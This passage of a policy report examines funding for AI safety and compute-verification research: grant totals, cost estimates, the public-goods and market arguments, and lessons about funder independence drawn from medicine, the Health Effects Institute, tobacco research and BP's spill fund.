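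Other philanthropies prefer open calls. Schmidt Sciences offered one- to three-year grants of up to $5 million for research on understanding and controlling the most advanced models. In June 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, ARIA, Google's charitable arm and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a $10 million call for research on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact (Hammond, 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Applicants had to explain why the market would not pay for their work, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. This is a sensible test for any fund that takes money from companies, because without it the fund could pay for research the companies would have done anyway.

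Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to support the testing of advanced models. It argues that the American, British and European institutes cannot carry out even their basic duties without outside expertise.

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Britain's later Alignment Project has attracted almost four times as much.

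Companies offer much of their support as computing rather than cash. Nvidia promised British researchers computing time worth $50 million a year for five years, through local cloud providers (The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*). The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). Researchers may value these gifts because computing is expensive, but they cannot use them to hire anyone, and the giver decides what dollar value to put on them.

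The table lists the main commitments to outside research with known totals. Pounds are converted at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's grant, which OpenAI reported as $7.5 million and the British government as £5.6 million.

| Source of money | Total | In dollars | Period | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | $36 million | First round, awarded February 2026 | 60 projects |
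| AI Security Institute's first grant scheme | About £4 million | $5 million | 12 months | 20 projects |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $79 million | Several years | Research teams |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | $10 million | From October 2023 | Outside researchers |
| Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million | $160 million | Agreed in 2026 | One nonprofit, Resolution |
| Call on interacting AI systems | $10 million | $10 million | Opened June 2026 | Open call |
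| Astralis Foundation's call on middle powers | About $10 million | $10 million | Closed October 2026 | Open call, mostly $100,000 to $2 million each |
| Nvidia (computing only) | $250 million | $250 million | Five years | British university groups |

Excluding Nvidia's computing, these commitments come to about $310 million. That figure overstates annual spending in that grantees will spend much of the money over several years, but it also leaves out many smaller grants, the budgets of government institutes and whatever developers spend on their own safety teams. The Paris Peace Forum's estimate of about $200 million a year in philanthropy is similar in scale.

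### What goes to verification

Hardly any of this money is for methods of checking what developers and states claim. Milton puts all spending on such methods to date at no more than £15 million, little more than half of what the Alignment Project raised for its first round. He counts about 15 full-time engineers worldwide and fewer than a dozen projects, fewer than three of which have more than five full-time staff.

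Milton's headcount and the Institute for Progress's figure of barely 50 people conflict less than they seem to, because he counts only engineers who work full-time on tools for international coordination. The institute's figure could include part-time researchers and people who study the subject without building anything.

A rough calculation suggests that Milton's spending estimate is plausible, despite his financial interest. If an engineer costs £150,000 a year, including overheads, 15 engineers cost £2.25 million a year and 50 people cost £7.5 million. Spending £15 million would take more than six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher. Most of the methods described earlier are recent, so total spending of £5 million to £15 million is about what one would expect.

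Philanthropies have shown some interest in verification. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, invited proposals for changes to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that would make it easier to verify how the chips are used. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, gives the example of a chip that can prove its location, which would help to enforce American export controls. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call from the Astralis Foundation, suggests that countries other than the United States and China could act as neutral parties when those two check each other's compliance. Verification is only one of the many subjects in the Astralis call, which is also open to writers and organisers of meetings.

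Private investors have begun to pay for one part of the field. Lucid Computing, the start-up whose testbed a government-funded team is attacking, raised $13 million on 4 November 2026 (Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026)). It has 15 staff, the same number as Milton's worldwide count of engineers. Lucid sells proof of where an AI model is running, which would be useful to a business that has promised to keep its customers' data inside the European Union.

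The same technology could help verify an international agreement, but investors will expect Lucid to build what customers want to buy. A business may pay to learn where its data is but has little reason to pay for a way to find a secret training run in another country, and no government has yet agreed to a treaty that would require such a method. Research on detecting secret training will therefore probably depend on public or philanthropic money for longer than research on verifying location.

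Current spending looks even smaller next to the cost of equipment. According to the Institute for Progress, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. By Milton's highest estimate, all the money spent on verification worldwide would have bought about six racks, leaving nothing for staff.

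### What a third of AI research and development would be

An early version of the Venice statement asked for funds equal to a third of global AI research and development spending. There is no official worldwide figure for that spending, so the sum has to be estimated. The largest technology companies report their total research and development spending, but not how much of it is for AI.

The calculation has to exclude capital spending. When a company builds a data centre, it records the cost as an investment, whether it will use the chips to train new models or to answer customers' questions. Only the use of chips for research belongs under research and development, where it appears as rent or annual depreciation. Adding the full cost of the data centre would count some chips twice and include many that are not used for research. If a definition included $300 billion of data-centre construction,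 the one-third target would rise by $100 billion.

The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or $13.4 billion at an annual rate. This is a low estimate of worldwide spending because it covers only one company.

For a high estimate, one can add everything that three of the largest companies spend on research and development, including work unrelated to AI. Their annual reports show $49.3 billion at Alphabet and $43.9 billion at Meta in 2024, and $32.5 billion at Microsoft in the year to June 2025:

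49.3 + 43.9 + 32.5 + 13.4 (OpenAI) = $139.1 billion

The middle row of the table assumes that a third of the three companies' research and development concerns AI. That share is a guess.

| Spending counted | Total a year | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | One third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | $13.4 billion | $0.13 billion | $0.67 billion | $4.5 billion |
| OpenAI and a third of the other three | $55.3 billion | $0.55 billion | $2.8 billion | $18.4 billion |
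| OpenAI and all of the other three | $139.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $46.4 billion |

All the rows leave out AI spending by Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Chinese developers, universities and governments, and the figures are more than a year old in a fast-growing industry, so the first two rows are probably too low for 2026. The last row also includes unrelated research, so it could be too high or too low.

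Even the lowest target, $4.5 billion a year, is about 14 times the $310 million of commitments listed earlier, and about 28 times the extra money that Britain promised its AI Security Institute. The highest, $46.4 billion, is about 150 times those commitments. If funding doubled every year from $310 million, it would take almost four years to reach the lowest target and more than seven to reach the highest, and the target would keep rising in the meantime.

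The signatories probably adopted the wording "a significant fraction", which is much easier to satisfy. Five per cent of the middle estimate would be $2.8 billion a year, about nine times present commitments. One per cent would be $550 million, which a few governments and philanthropies could plausibly raise within a year or two. Few people would call 1 per cent a significant fraction, but it would pay for much more outside research than happens today.

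### Whether researchers could use it

The Alignment Project's applications give a rough indication of how much more money researchers could use. Giving all 800 applicants the average grant of £450,000 would have cost the institute £360 million (about $480 million), and giving each the maximum of £1 million would have cost just under $1.1 billion. Even if every proposal deserved support and the grantees spent the larger sum in a single year, it would be less than a quarter of the lowest one-third target.

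The call covered only alignment, was open for six weeks and offered no grant above £1 million, so it does not measure the whole supply of researchers. A larger, more permanent fund would attract people who did not apply, and some would move from other fields, as the economists and physicists in the first round did. But training them takes time, and they need experienced supervisors.

Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new teams is one of the main obstacles to spending money well. It admits that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It aims to have between 40 and 80 staff within two years, and its salaries are well above those usual at universities and nonprofits. It does not currently plan to take on researchers who need a lot of supervision. A fund that grew too quickly might have the same effect on a larger scale,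 raising salaries and moving researchers between employers without adding many new researchers.

The best argument that safety research could absorb billions is that AI systems may soon do much of the work, which would let a fund spend on computing instead of waiting for people to finish training. Resolution intends to work this way. It first sought $100 million to $150 million and is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if its early results are good. Four or five organisations of that size could use up the lowest one-third target.

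But Resolution says automated research may not work in time. AI systems make mistakes, and where the quality of research depends on judgment, some of these mistakes are very hard for people to catch. More computing would then produce more results, but not more reliable ones. The case for spending billions soon therefore depends on whether automated research will work in time, which is still unsettled. There is a case for spending several hundred million dollars more even if it doesn't, because the Alignment Project turned away more than 700 applicants.

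In verification, the shortage of people is much more severe. If a fund received $4.5 billion a year and gave half to verification, it would have about $45 million for each of the 50 people whom the Institute for Progress counts. A realistic programme would be far smaller. Suppose that it employed 200 people, four times that number, at $300,000 each, and spent $50 million on a cluster for them to experiment on:

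(200 × $300,000) + $50 million = $110 million in the first year

This would be more than five times Milton's highest estimate of all spending to date, but only about 2.5 per cent of the lowest one-third target. The fund's backers could therefore begin serious work on verification long before they agreed on what fraction of AI research and development spending they owed. Finding and training the other 150 people would probably take longer than raising the money.

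## The argument for public money and the objections to it

A verification programme with 200 staff and its own chips might cost about $110 million in its first year. Governments could easily afford that, but it doesn't follow that they should pay. Companies might do the research because their customers want it, and philanthropies might start sooner. The argument for a public fund has five premises:

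1. Verification methods are a public good, so each state or company gains by letting another pay for them.
2. Developers cannot supply credible checks on themselves.
3. Markets and philanthropies will supply too little of the research.
4. Lack of money is what holds the research back.
5. A public fund would add research without doing comparable harm.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A published method for estimating training compute also qualifies. A French inspector can use it without leaving less for a Japanese inspector, and both can use it even if their governments paid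 nothing.

Some things a fund might pay for are club goods, which are non-rival but excludable, rather than public goods. Software is a club good when a company keeps it secret and can charge for access. A secret set of test questions is also a club good, and it has to stay secret to be useful.

A simple example shows why public goods attract too little money. Suppose that a method costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $60 million to each of five countries. Together they would gain $300 million, but none would pay the whole cost alone. If they shared it equally, each would pay $20 million and come out $40 million ahead. A country that expected the other four to go ahead without it could pay nothing and come out $60 million ahead. If every government reasons this way, nobody develops the method. With v for the method's value to each country and C for its cost:

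the research is worthwhile if v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > C

a country will pay for it alone only if its own v > C

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by an international group of scientists, points out that rival nations and companies share an interest in some safety research, because AI failures in one place can cause harm anywhere. This shared interest doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride, since all five countries in the example want the method but each would save money if the others paid for it.

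The temptation matters less if one country wants the method enough to pay for it alone. If one of the five valued it at $150 million, that country would pay, and the others would benefit for free. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers may sometimes act this way on AI safety. The United States or China could easily afford $110 million, and an agreement it could verify might be worth far more. Free riding alone can't explain why neither has built the tools. A more likely explanation is that neither government has yet decided that it wants such an agreement.

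The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose efforts determine the result, and AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* applies his classification to AI. Inventing a verification method takes only one successful team, so a single donor could pay for it. But a fund cannot buy a country's consent to inspections, and one country that refuses them can host the data centre that everyone else has agreed not to build.

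### Why a developer's own word is not enough

Developers know their models better than anyone, but a developer with a dangerous model has reason to publish the same reassuring results as a developer with a safe one.

Suppose that 80 of 100 new models are safe and that all 80 pass their developers' tests. If the developers also pass 12 of the 20 dangerous models, 13 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous. If an independent evaluator would pass the same 80 safe models but only two of the dangerous ones, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. Passing any test is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it.

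Competition makes leniency more tempting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind those that put speed first, and there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. It also reports that OpenAI released its Astra model after testers told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Outside checks therefore don't always change a company's decision.

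The premise is a good reason to keep developers from judging themselves, but they can still help to build the tools. Their engineers could write checking software or design a secure chip, as long as outsiders can inspect it, attack it and decide what its results mean.

### What customers will pay for

Several companies already sell verification to businesses. Lucid Computing, the start-up that raised $13 million in November 2026, issues an "AI Passport" for each answer a model gives. Nexithon Technologies describes this as a cryptographic receipt that identifies the model, records the results of policy checks and attests to the machine that produced the answer. OPAQUE sells proof that data, models and the actions of AI agents stayed private and followed approved policies. It names Anthropic and the software company ServiceNow among its customers and partners. EQTY Lab (2024) announced certificates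 that cover training as well as finished models, with its first clients in life sciences, finance, media and the public sector.

Customers have good reason to buy proof of which model they are using, as well as proof of where their data is. A bank that pays for an expensive model wants to know that its supplier hasn't substituted a cheaper one. The same check would help an auditor compare the deployed model with the tested one, so the market may pay for part of what is needed to verify the safeguards and threshold claims.

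In these cases the supplier usually wants the check to succeed, because a valid receipt helps it sell its service. A state that is secretly breaking an agreement wants the check to fail. Treaty partners therefore need several things that few customers would pay for:

- Protection against the owner. A bank doesn't expect its cloud provider to extract keys from a chip, but a treaty partner has to allow for it. In MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page for prospective researchers, Lucid's co-founder lists what an attacker with physical access could achieve as a subject for research.
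- A complete count. Lucid can vouch only for chips that their owners have enrolled, and it cannot find a hidden cluster.
- Detection of forbidden work. A customer cares about its own job, not about the other chips in the building.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly thinks some verification research fits easily with companies' incentives to offer trustworthy services, but it would be surprised if industry reached the level of security that states demand in arms control. The Institute for Progress also considers most of the promising technologies too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone.

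Even the commercial market is unproven. Lucid has its first contracts, but its revenue comes from engineering services and renting out computing power, according to Nexithon Technologies. Regulators could create more demand by requiring proof, and customers would then pay for some of the research that a fund might otherwise support.

Companies also have some incentive to make AI systems safer, as opposed to proving things about them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In the model, competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the developer may invest too little, because a safer model benefits the businesses and their customers in ways the developer can't fully charge for.

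*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a more hopeful case. In its model, a disaster would end the profits of two competing companies, and the risk grows as their systems get further ahead of what is safe. If the companies are level with each other and only a little past the safe point, both pause, but if they are far past it, they race. The desire to protect profits can therefore make companies cautious without government involvement. However, the model includes only the harm to the companies, and it assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate, which a public fund would aim to raise.

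### Whether philanthropy can do the rest

Philanthropies already pay for much of the outside research, and they may soon have far more to give. Anthropic and OpenAI were planning stock market listings in September 2026 that could make many of their shareholders into large donors. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. In the interview, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, supposes that donors would spend a tenth of that each year, or nearly $40 billion. A $110 million verification programme would cost about 0.3 per cent of that annual spending.

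Berger argues this is a natural job for philanthropy because governments are slower. He says Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, clearly would not exist without donors. The people it trains could later work for regulators.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for scrutinising AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. If the valuations fell sharply, donors would have less to give just when the companies had most reason to cut their own safety spending. Government money is also risky because a new administration can cancel a programme, so a mixture of government money and donations would be safer than either alone.

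The claim that philanthropies will provide too little money is weak for a programme of this size over the next few years. They can afford to fund it, though nobody knows whether they will. The claim is stronger for work that must continue for decades or that requires access to government secrets.

### What money can and cannot buy

Public money can directly buy chips, which verification researchers need to test their methods on real hardware and evaluators need to test models properly. The Paris Peace Forum points out that a model's measured ability keeps rising with the computing power the evaluator can use. A poorly equipped group may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

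The Paris Peace Forum finds that access to models has improved mainly for a small circle of national bodies and approved evaluators, while other researchers rely on arrangements that developers can withdraw. Extra grants wouldn't change this, but a law might. *Position* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier developers to publish small "analog" versions of their models. A developer would make one by distillation, training a small model to imitate the large one, and outsiders could then study its inner workings freely. The proposal depends on their findings applying to the full-sized model. Even if they did, the small model would not show how the developer had configured its service.

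Training people takes time as well as money. The Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people in verification, but the field may be growing faster than that figure suggests. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on verifying AI development that the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised in May 2026. Not all of them work on the subject full-time, but the turnout shows that a fund could recruit people with related skills.

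Finally, governments have to want the results, though the research may itself make them more interested. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that better tools would make a treaty less costly and therefore more likely. He says he is not an expert, but his reasoning is sound.

A lack of money therefore limits compute verification, because funding would buy the missing equipment and, more slowly, the missing people. It is less of a constraint on research that requires looking inside developers' systems.

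### Could a fund do harm?

A new fund might displace existing grants and raise the cost of research. Suppose donors spend $50 million a year on a field and a government fund adds $100 million. If the donors then move $20 million elsewhere, the total is $130 million. If competition for staff also raises costs by 20 per cent, the $130 million buys only what about $108 million bought before, so the fund's $100 million has added about $58 million worth of research.

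Nobody has measured this effect for AI safety. If donors closely adjusted their giving to one another's, others should have stepped in when FTX's research fund collapsed. None was ready to, which is a little evidence that the effect is limited. Another risk is that new money funds more of the same work. The Paris Peace Forum cites research finding that money entering a field tends to strengthen its existing networks more than it widens the range of questions. A fund for verification would therefore have to recruit chip and security specialists deliberately.

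Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement", and it creates a conflict between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous abilities. The nonprofit LawZero, which received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, says that "safety is itself a core capability" (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). A method that makes AI agents more reliable makes them easier to control and to sell. Evaluations can also help developers, who may use realistic test tasks as training material.

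The risk is much smaller for compute verification, because a better way to read a power meter or catch a false log does almost nothing to improve a model. Funders who worry about spillover therefore have good reason to start there.

Critics may also fear that a fund would let governments postpone rules, since politicians can always say they are waiting for better evidence. The danger depends on the rule. Basic audits need no new science, so research is no excuse for delaying them. Limits on training that rival states could verify do require new methods, and research shortens the wait for those. Governments could guard against open-ended delay by setting a date for a decision, whatever the state of the research.

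Others have the opposite worry, that government intervention would protect the largest AI companies from competition. This objection applies less to research grants than to compulsory audits, because grants impose no costs on small developers. It would become stronger if regulators later required verification equipment that only large companies could afford.

### Audits, liability, tax credits and larger institutes

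Governments could also get more checking by making developers pay for audits. A draft American bill from June 2026, described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, would require developers to hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would assess whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed them. The bill would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, so supporters would have to give up some future rules to get the audits. Transformer expected opposition from both parties in the House of Representatives.

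Compulsory audits settle who pays for routine checks and create customers for better tools. They do less for basic research. If an audit firm spent $20 million developing a method to detect hidden abilities in AI models and then published it, competitors would copy it. If the firm kept the method secret, outsiders would find it harder to check the firm's conclusions.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to avoid harm, but a company can lose no more than it has:

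expected cost to the company = probability of disaster × damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, making it worth $10 billion to society. A company with $200 billion in assets would save only $1 billion in expected liability, so it would not spend $3 billion on the measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that owners also lose their future profits if the company fails, which can make them more careful, though companies that mainly fear losing to competitors may take even less care. It adds that owners may expect the government to rescue them or compensate the victims.

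Insurers could correct some of this by setting safety standards, refusing to cover reckless companies or paying for research themselves. But liability works only if a court can trace the harm to a company, and it does not help a state that suspects another of running a secret data centre.

A tax credit would make research cheaper for companies without changing what they want from it. With a 30 per cent credit, a $10 million project costs a company $7 million, so the company would fund one it values at $8 million. But a company gains nothing from a tool that could expose its own hidden training run, so no credit below 100 per cent would make that tool worth building. An ordinary credit also does little for universities and nonprofits, which generally pay no tax on profits.

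Larger government institutes are the closest substitute for a fund. They can see classified information and often have better access to models than outside researchers. Their budgets vary greatly. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American counterpart, CAISI, at $10 million. The draft American bill would give CAISI $100 million a year. Berger warns that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. An institute also answers to one government, so it could develop a good method and still fail to convince a rival state.

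### Which research needs public money

The premises support public money for some kinds of research much better than for others.

| Research | Who else might pay | Main obstacle besides money | Case for public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of where a model ran or which model answered | Business customers | Uncertain demand | Weak, except for independent attacks on the products |
| Routine audits | Developers | No general legal duty | Weak |
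| Better evaluation methods | Philanthropies, and developers for some of it | Access to models | Good, if access comes with it |
| Compute verification between states | Philanthropies | Trained people and interested governments | Strong |
| Research that makes models safer | Developers, philanthropies and single governments | Experienced researchers | Mixed; best for work that no developer would fund |

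The case for public funding is strongest for compute verification because customers have no use for much of it, developers may prefer not to have it, and it adds little to what AI can do. A philanthropy could still pay for the first few years, as long as governments told it what they would need to check.

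## Keeping research independent of those who pay

Every likely donor to a safety and verification fund has a stake in what the researchers find. A developer wants good results for its own models, a government may want them for its national industry, and a philanthropy may own shares in the companies under study. If the fund refused money from all of them, it would have none, so it has to accept their money and limit what they can influence.

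Independence is easier to check in parts, because each part leaves its own evidence:

- Questions and methods: who writes the call for proposals, and who can change a study's plan. Drafts of the call would show whether a donor had a topic removed.
- Selection: who chooses the projects. The evidence is the reviewers' names and interests, and whether the winners match the reviewers' ranking.
- Access and data: who can grant or withdraw the use of models, records and equipment. The contracts should settle this.
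- Publication: who can delay, edit or block the findings, and for how long.
- Future income: who loses money or work if the findings are unwelcome. This could be the researchers, the fund's staff or the donors themselves.

A payer who controls only one part of the research process can still influence what the public learns. For example, if a company has no say in selection but can refuse access to its models, researchers will study something else.

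### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

The best measurements of how industry sponsorship relates to research outcomes come from medicine, where thousands of trials test similar products and most disclose who paid. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies of this relationship in a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Those studies compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

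A 2017 review found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that a drug or device worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). An earlier version of the review also found sponsored studies less likely to detect harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, but the 2017 figures on harms were too imprecise to show a difference.

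Standard checks of a study's quality don't catch a sponsor's influence on its results. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did no worse on the usual measures and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment). *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports that, among reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight, three of the four sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor. With only four sponsored reviews, the size of the difference is very uncertain. But most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so a quality score would not have distinguished the two groups.

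A company can run a careful trial of its product against a weak competitor, or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished. A frontier developer could likewise run a careful evaluation that addresses an easy question. Reviewers who looked only at the finished work would find little wrong with it.

These comparisons cannot prove that the money caused the difference, since companies may sponsor the more promising products. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* narrows the comparison to trials with at least some industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that industry paid for alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent). Mixed funding may reduce bias a little, or companies may choose to share the cost of riskier trials. It is hard to tell which, because outsiders had open access to the data from only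 five of the 409 trials.

The bias also depends on what the sponsor wants the research for. Animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, found larger benefits when industry had not sponsored them, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. A plausible explanation is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, so exaggerated results would cost them money. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. An AI developer might similarly want accurate tests of a model's dangers for its own decisions and reassuring results for publication.

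### An institute with two opposed payers

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American organisation founded in 1980, studies the health effects of vehicle emissions and has long taken money from companies with a direct interest in its findings. Half its money typically comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates emissions, and half from makers of vehicles and engines (28 of them in 2000).

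An independent board of directors governs the institute. Its Research Committee plans and oversees studies, and a separate Review Committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, assesses the results. According to the EPA's grant record, *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*, the agency awards the overall grant but does not fund or establish the projects under it.

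The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s, over two studies that linked air pollution to early death. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that deaths were 26 per cent more frequent in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities, with fine-particle data for 50 of them, and found a difference of 17 per cent. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set a new limit on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

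Harvard and the cancer society asked HEI to organise a reanalysis and offered complete access to their data. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the arrangements in unusual detail:

1. The board appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the work. It did not consider anyone affiliated with the original studies. People who had publicly discussed the new pollution limit could serve, but the board weighed the content and tone of what they had said.
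2. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel first assessed their competence and then looked for conflicts of interest, such as advocacy research on the limit or close collaboration with the original authors. It recommended a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
3. All sides signed an agreement on the data in March 1998. The original researchers kept ownership, and Krewski's team had to use a secure computing facility and later return or dispose of its copies.
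4. The team wrote a plan of analysis, which HEI presented for public comment in April 1998. A separate group then audited a sample of the original records.
5. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they did none of the analysis. A special panel of the Review Committee assessed the finished work.

Krewski's team reproduced the original figures almost exactly. It estimated the relative risk (the death rate in the most polluted city divided by that in the least polluted) at 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 in the original. For the cancer society study, it estimated 1.18, compared with 1.17 in the original.

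The team then tried other statistical models and added variables that the original studies had not used. Most made little difference, but the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, allowing for the fall in pollution over the study period also weakened the link substantially, though it remained statistically significant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The findings gave the EPA confirmation of the link but gave industry new reasons to question its cause. Neither reviewed the document before publication.

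The Health Effects Institute has also corrected research it funded. When researchers found a problem in 2002 with a statistical model common in air pollution studies, the institute published revised analyses of a major study.

Having funders with opposing interests probably helped keep the institute independent as much as the committees did. The EPA and the companies would each object if the institute favoured the other. A fund financed only by AI developers would lack this check, since they all benefit when tests make AI look safe. A government eager for AI investment might not provide much of a check either.

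The procedure took 39 months, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to HEI's publication of the report in July 2000. Eleven of those months passed before everyone had signed the data agreement. An AI fund that took as long would report on models that their developers had already replaced several times.

### How the tobacco companies used honest scientists

The tobacco industry's research body was also quite independent on paper. In January 1954, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to appoint an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". They set up an organisation, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its advisory board awarded grants to outside scientists, most of whom were free to publish what they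 found.

In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that tobacco companies had spent decades deceiving the public about smoking, and an appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009. She found that the industry-funded Council for Tobacco Research had served the companies' public relations and legal defence. Much of the research its advisory board approved concerned the basic biology of disease and had little bearing on whether cigarettes caused it. The companies could cite this work to claim that the question was still open.

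The council also ran "special projects" that bypassed the advisory board. Industry lawyers helped choose them, often to produce evidence or friendly expert witnesses for lawsuits and government hearings. Meanwhile, the companies kept their own damaging research secret. They dissolved the council under their 1998 settlement with American states.

An audit of only the ordinary grants would have found reputable scientists, expert review and genuine publications. But the tobacco industry still decided which questions mattered, and it controlled what its own records revealed and a second channel of funding. This does not show that AI companies behave as tobacco companies did. However, a fund could pay for excellent theoretical work on AI for years without ever examining a developer's claims, and developers could cite their donations to it as proof of openness.

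### A fixed sum after an oil spill

The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative began with a single funder, BP, whose legal bills could depend on the science. In May 2010, while oil was still flowing from its damaged well, BP promised $500 million over ten years to study the spill's effects. A 2011 agreement between BP and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states, set broad research themes and gave control of the spending to a board of 20 scientists. BP and the Alliance each appointed half of the board.

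The board chose projects through competitions with outside peer review. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to deposit their data in a public archive. These rules were fairly good, but BP's right to appoint half the board was a clear weakness. A safety fund could avoid this by having universities or scientific academies appoint board members.

The fixed sum also protected the researchers. BP had committed the money in advance and nobody expected a second $500 million, so the board had less reason to please the company. But such a programme ends when the money does, and this one closed in 2020. Board members and managers wrote several of the best-known accounts of its achievements. Those accounts are better evidence of the programme's rules than of whether the board avoided awkward subjects. A new fund could pay for an outside evaluation from the start.

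### OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project

OpenAI says its £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. It says the money let the AI Security Institute support more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. If this account is complete, OpenAI had little opportunity to steer that funding round, because the projects were proposed before it made the gift.

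The timing does not protect the institute's independence in later rounds. The hope of another donation could give it a reason to avoid awkward topics, in addition to its need for access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

The gift also left OpenAI in control of access to its models. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders can contribute theory and more exploratory ideas. It has a reasonable argument for the outside work, since theory might still matter if today's methods fail. But research on frontier models is difficult for outsiders partly because developers restrict access. If a fund accepted that division of labour, OpenAI's staff would do most of the research on OpenAI's models.

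Advisers, like donors, can have overlapping interests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, expert advisers guide the project's "direction and research focus", which gives them influence over the questions it studies. One adviser, Yoshua Bengio, also leads a project that it funds. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) adds that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, citing his position as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Kahl objects that although each role may be properly governed, nobody has been shown to check how the roles fit together. This is not evidence that Bengio influenced his own grant, but in a field with few senior experts, the same people will keep appearing as advisers, reviewers and applicants.

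The table compares the four programmes.

| Part | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
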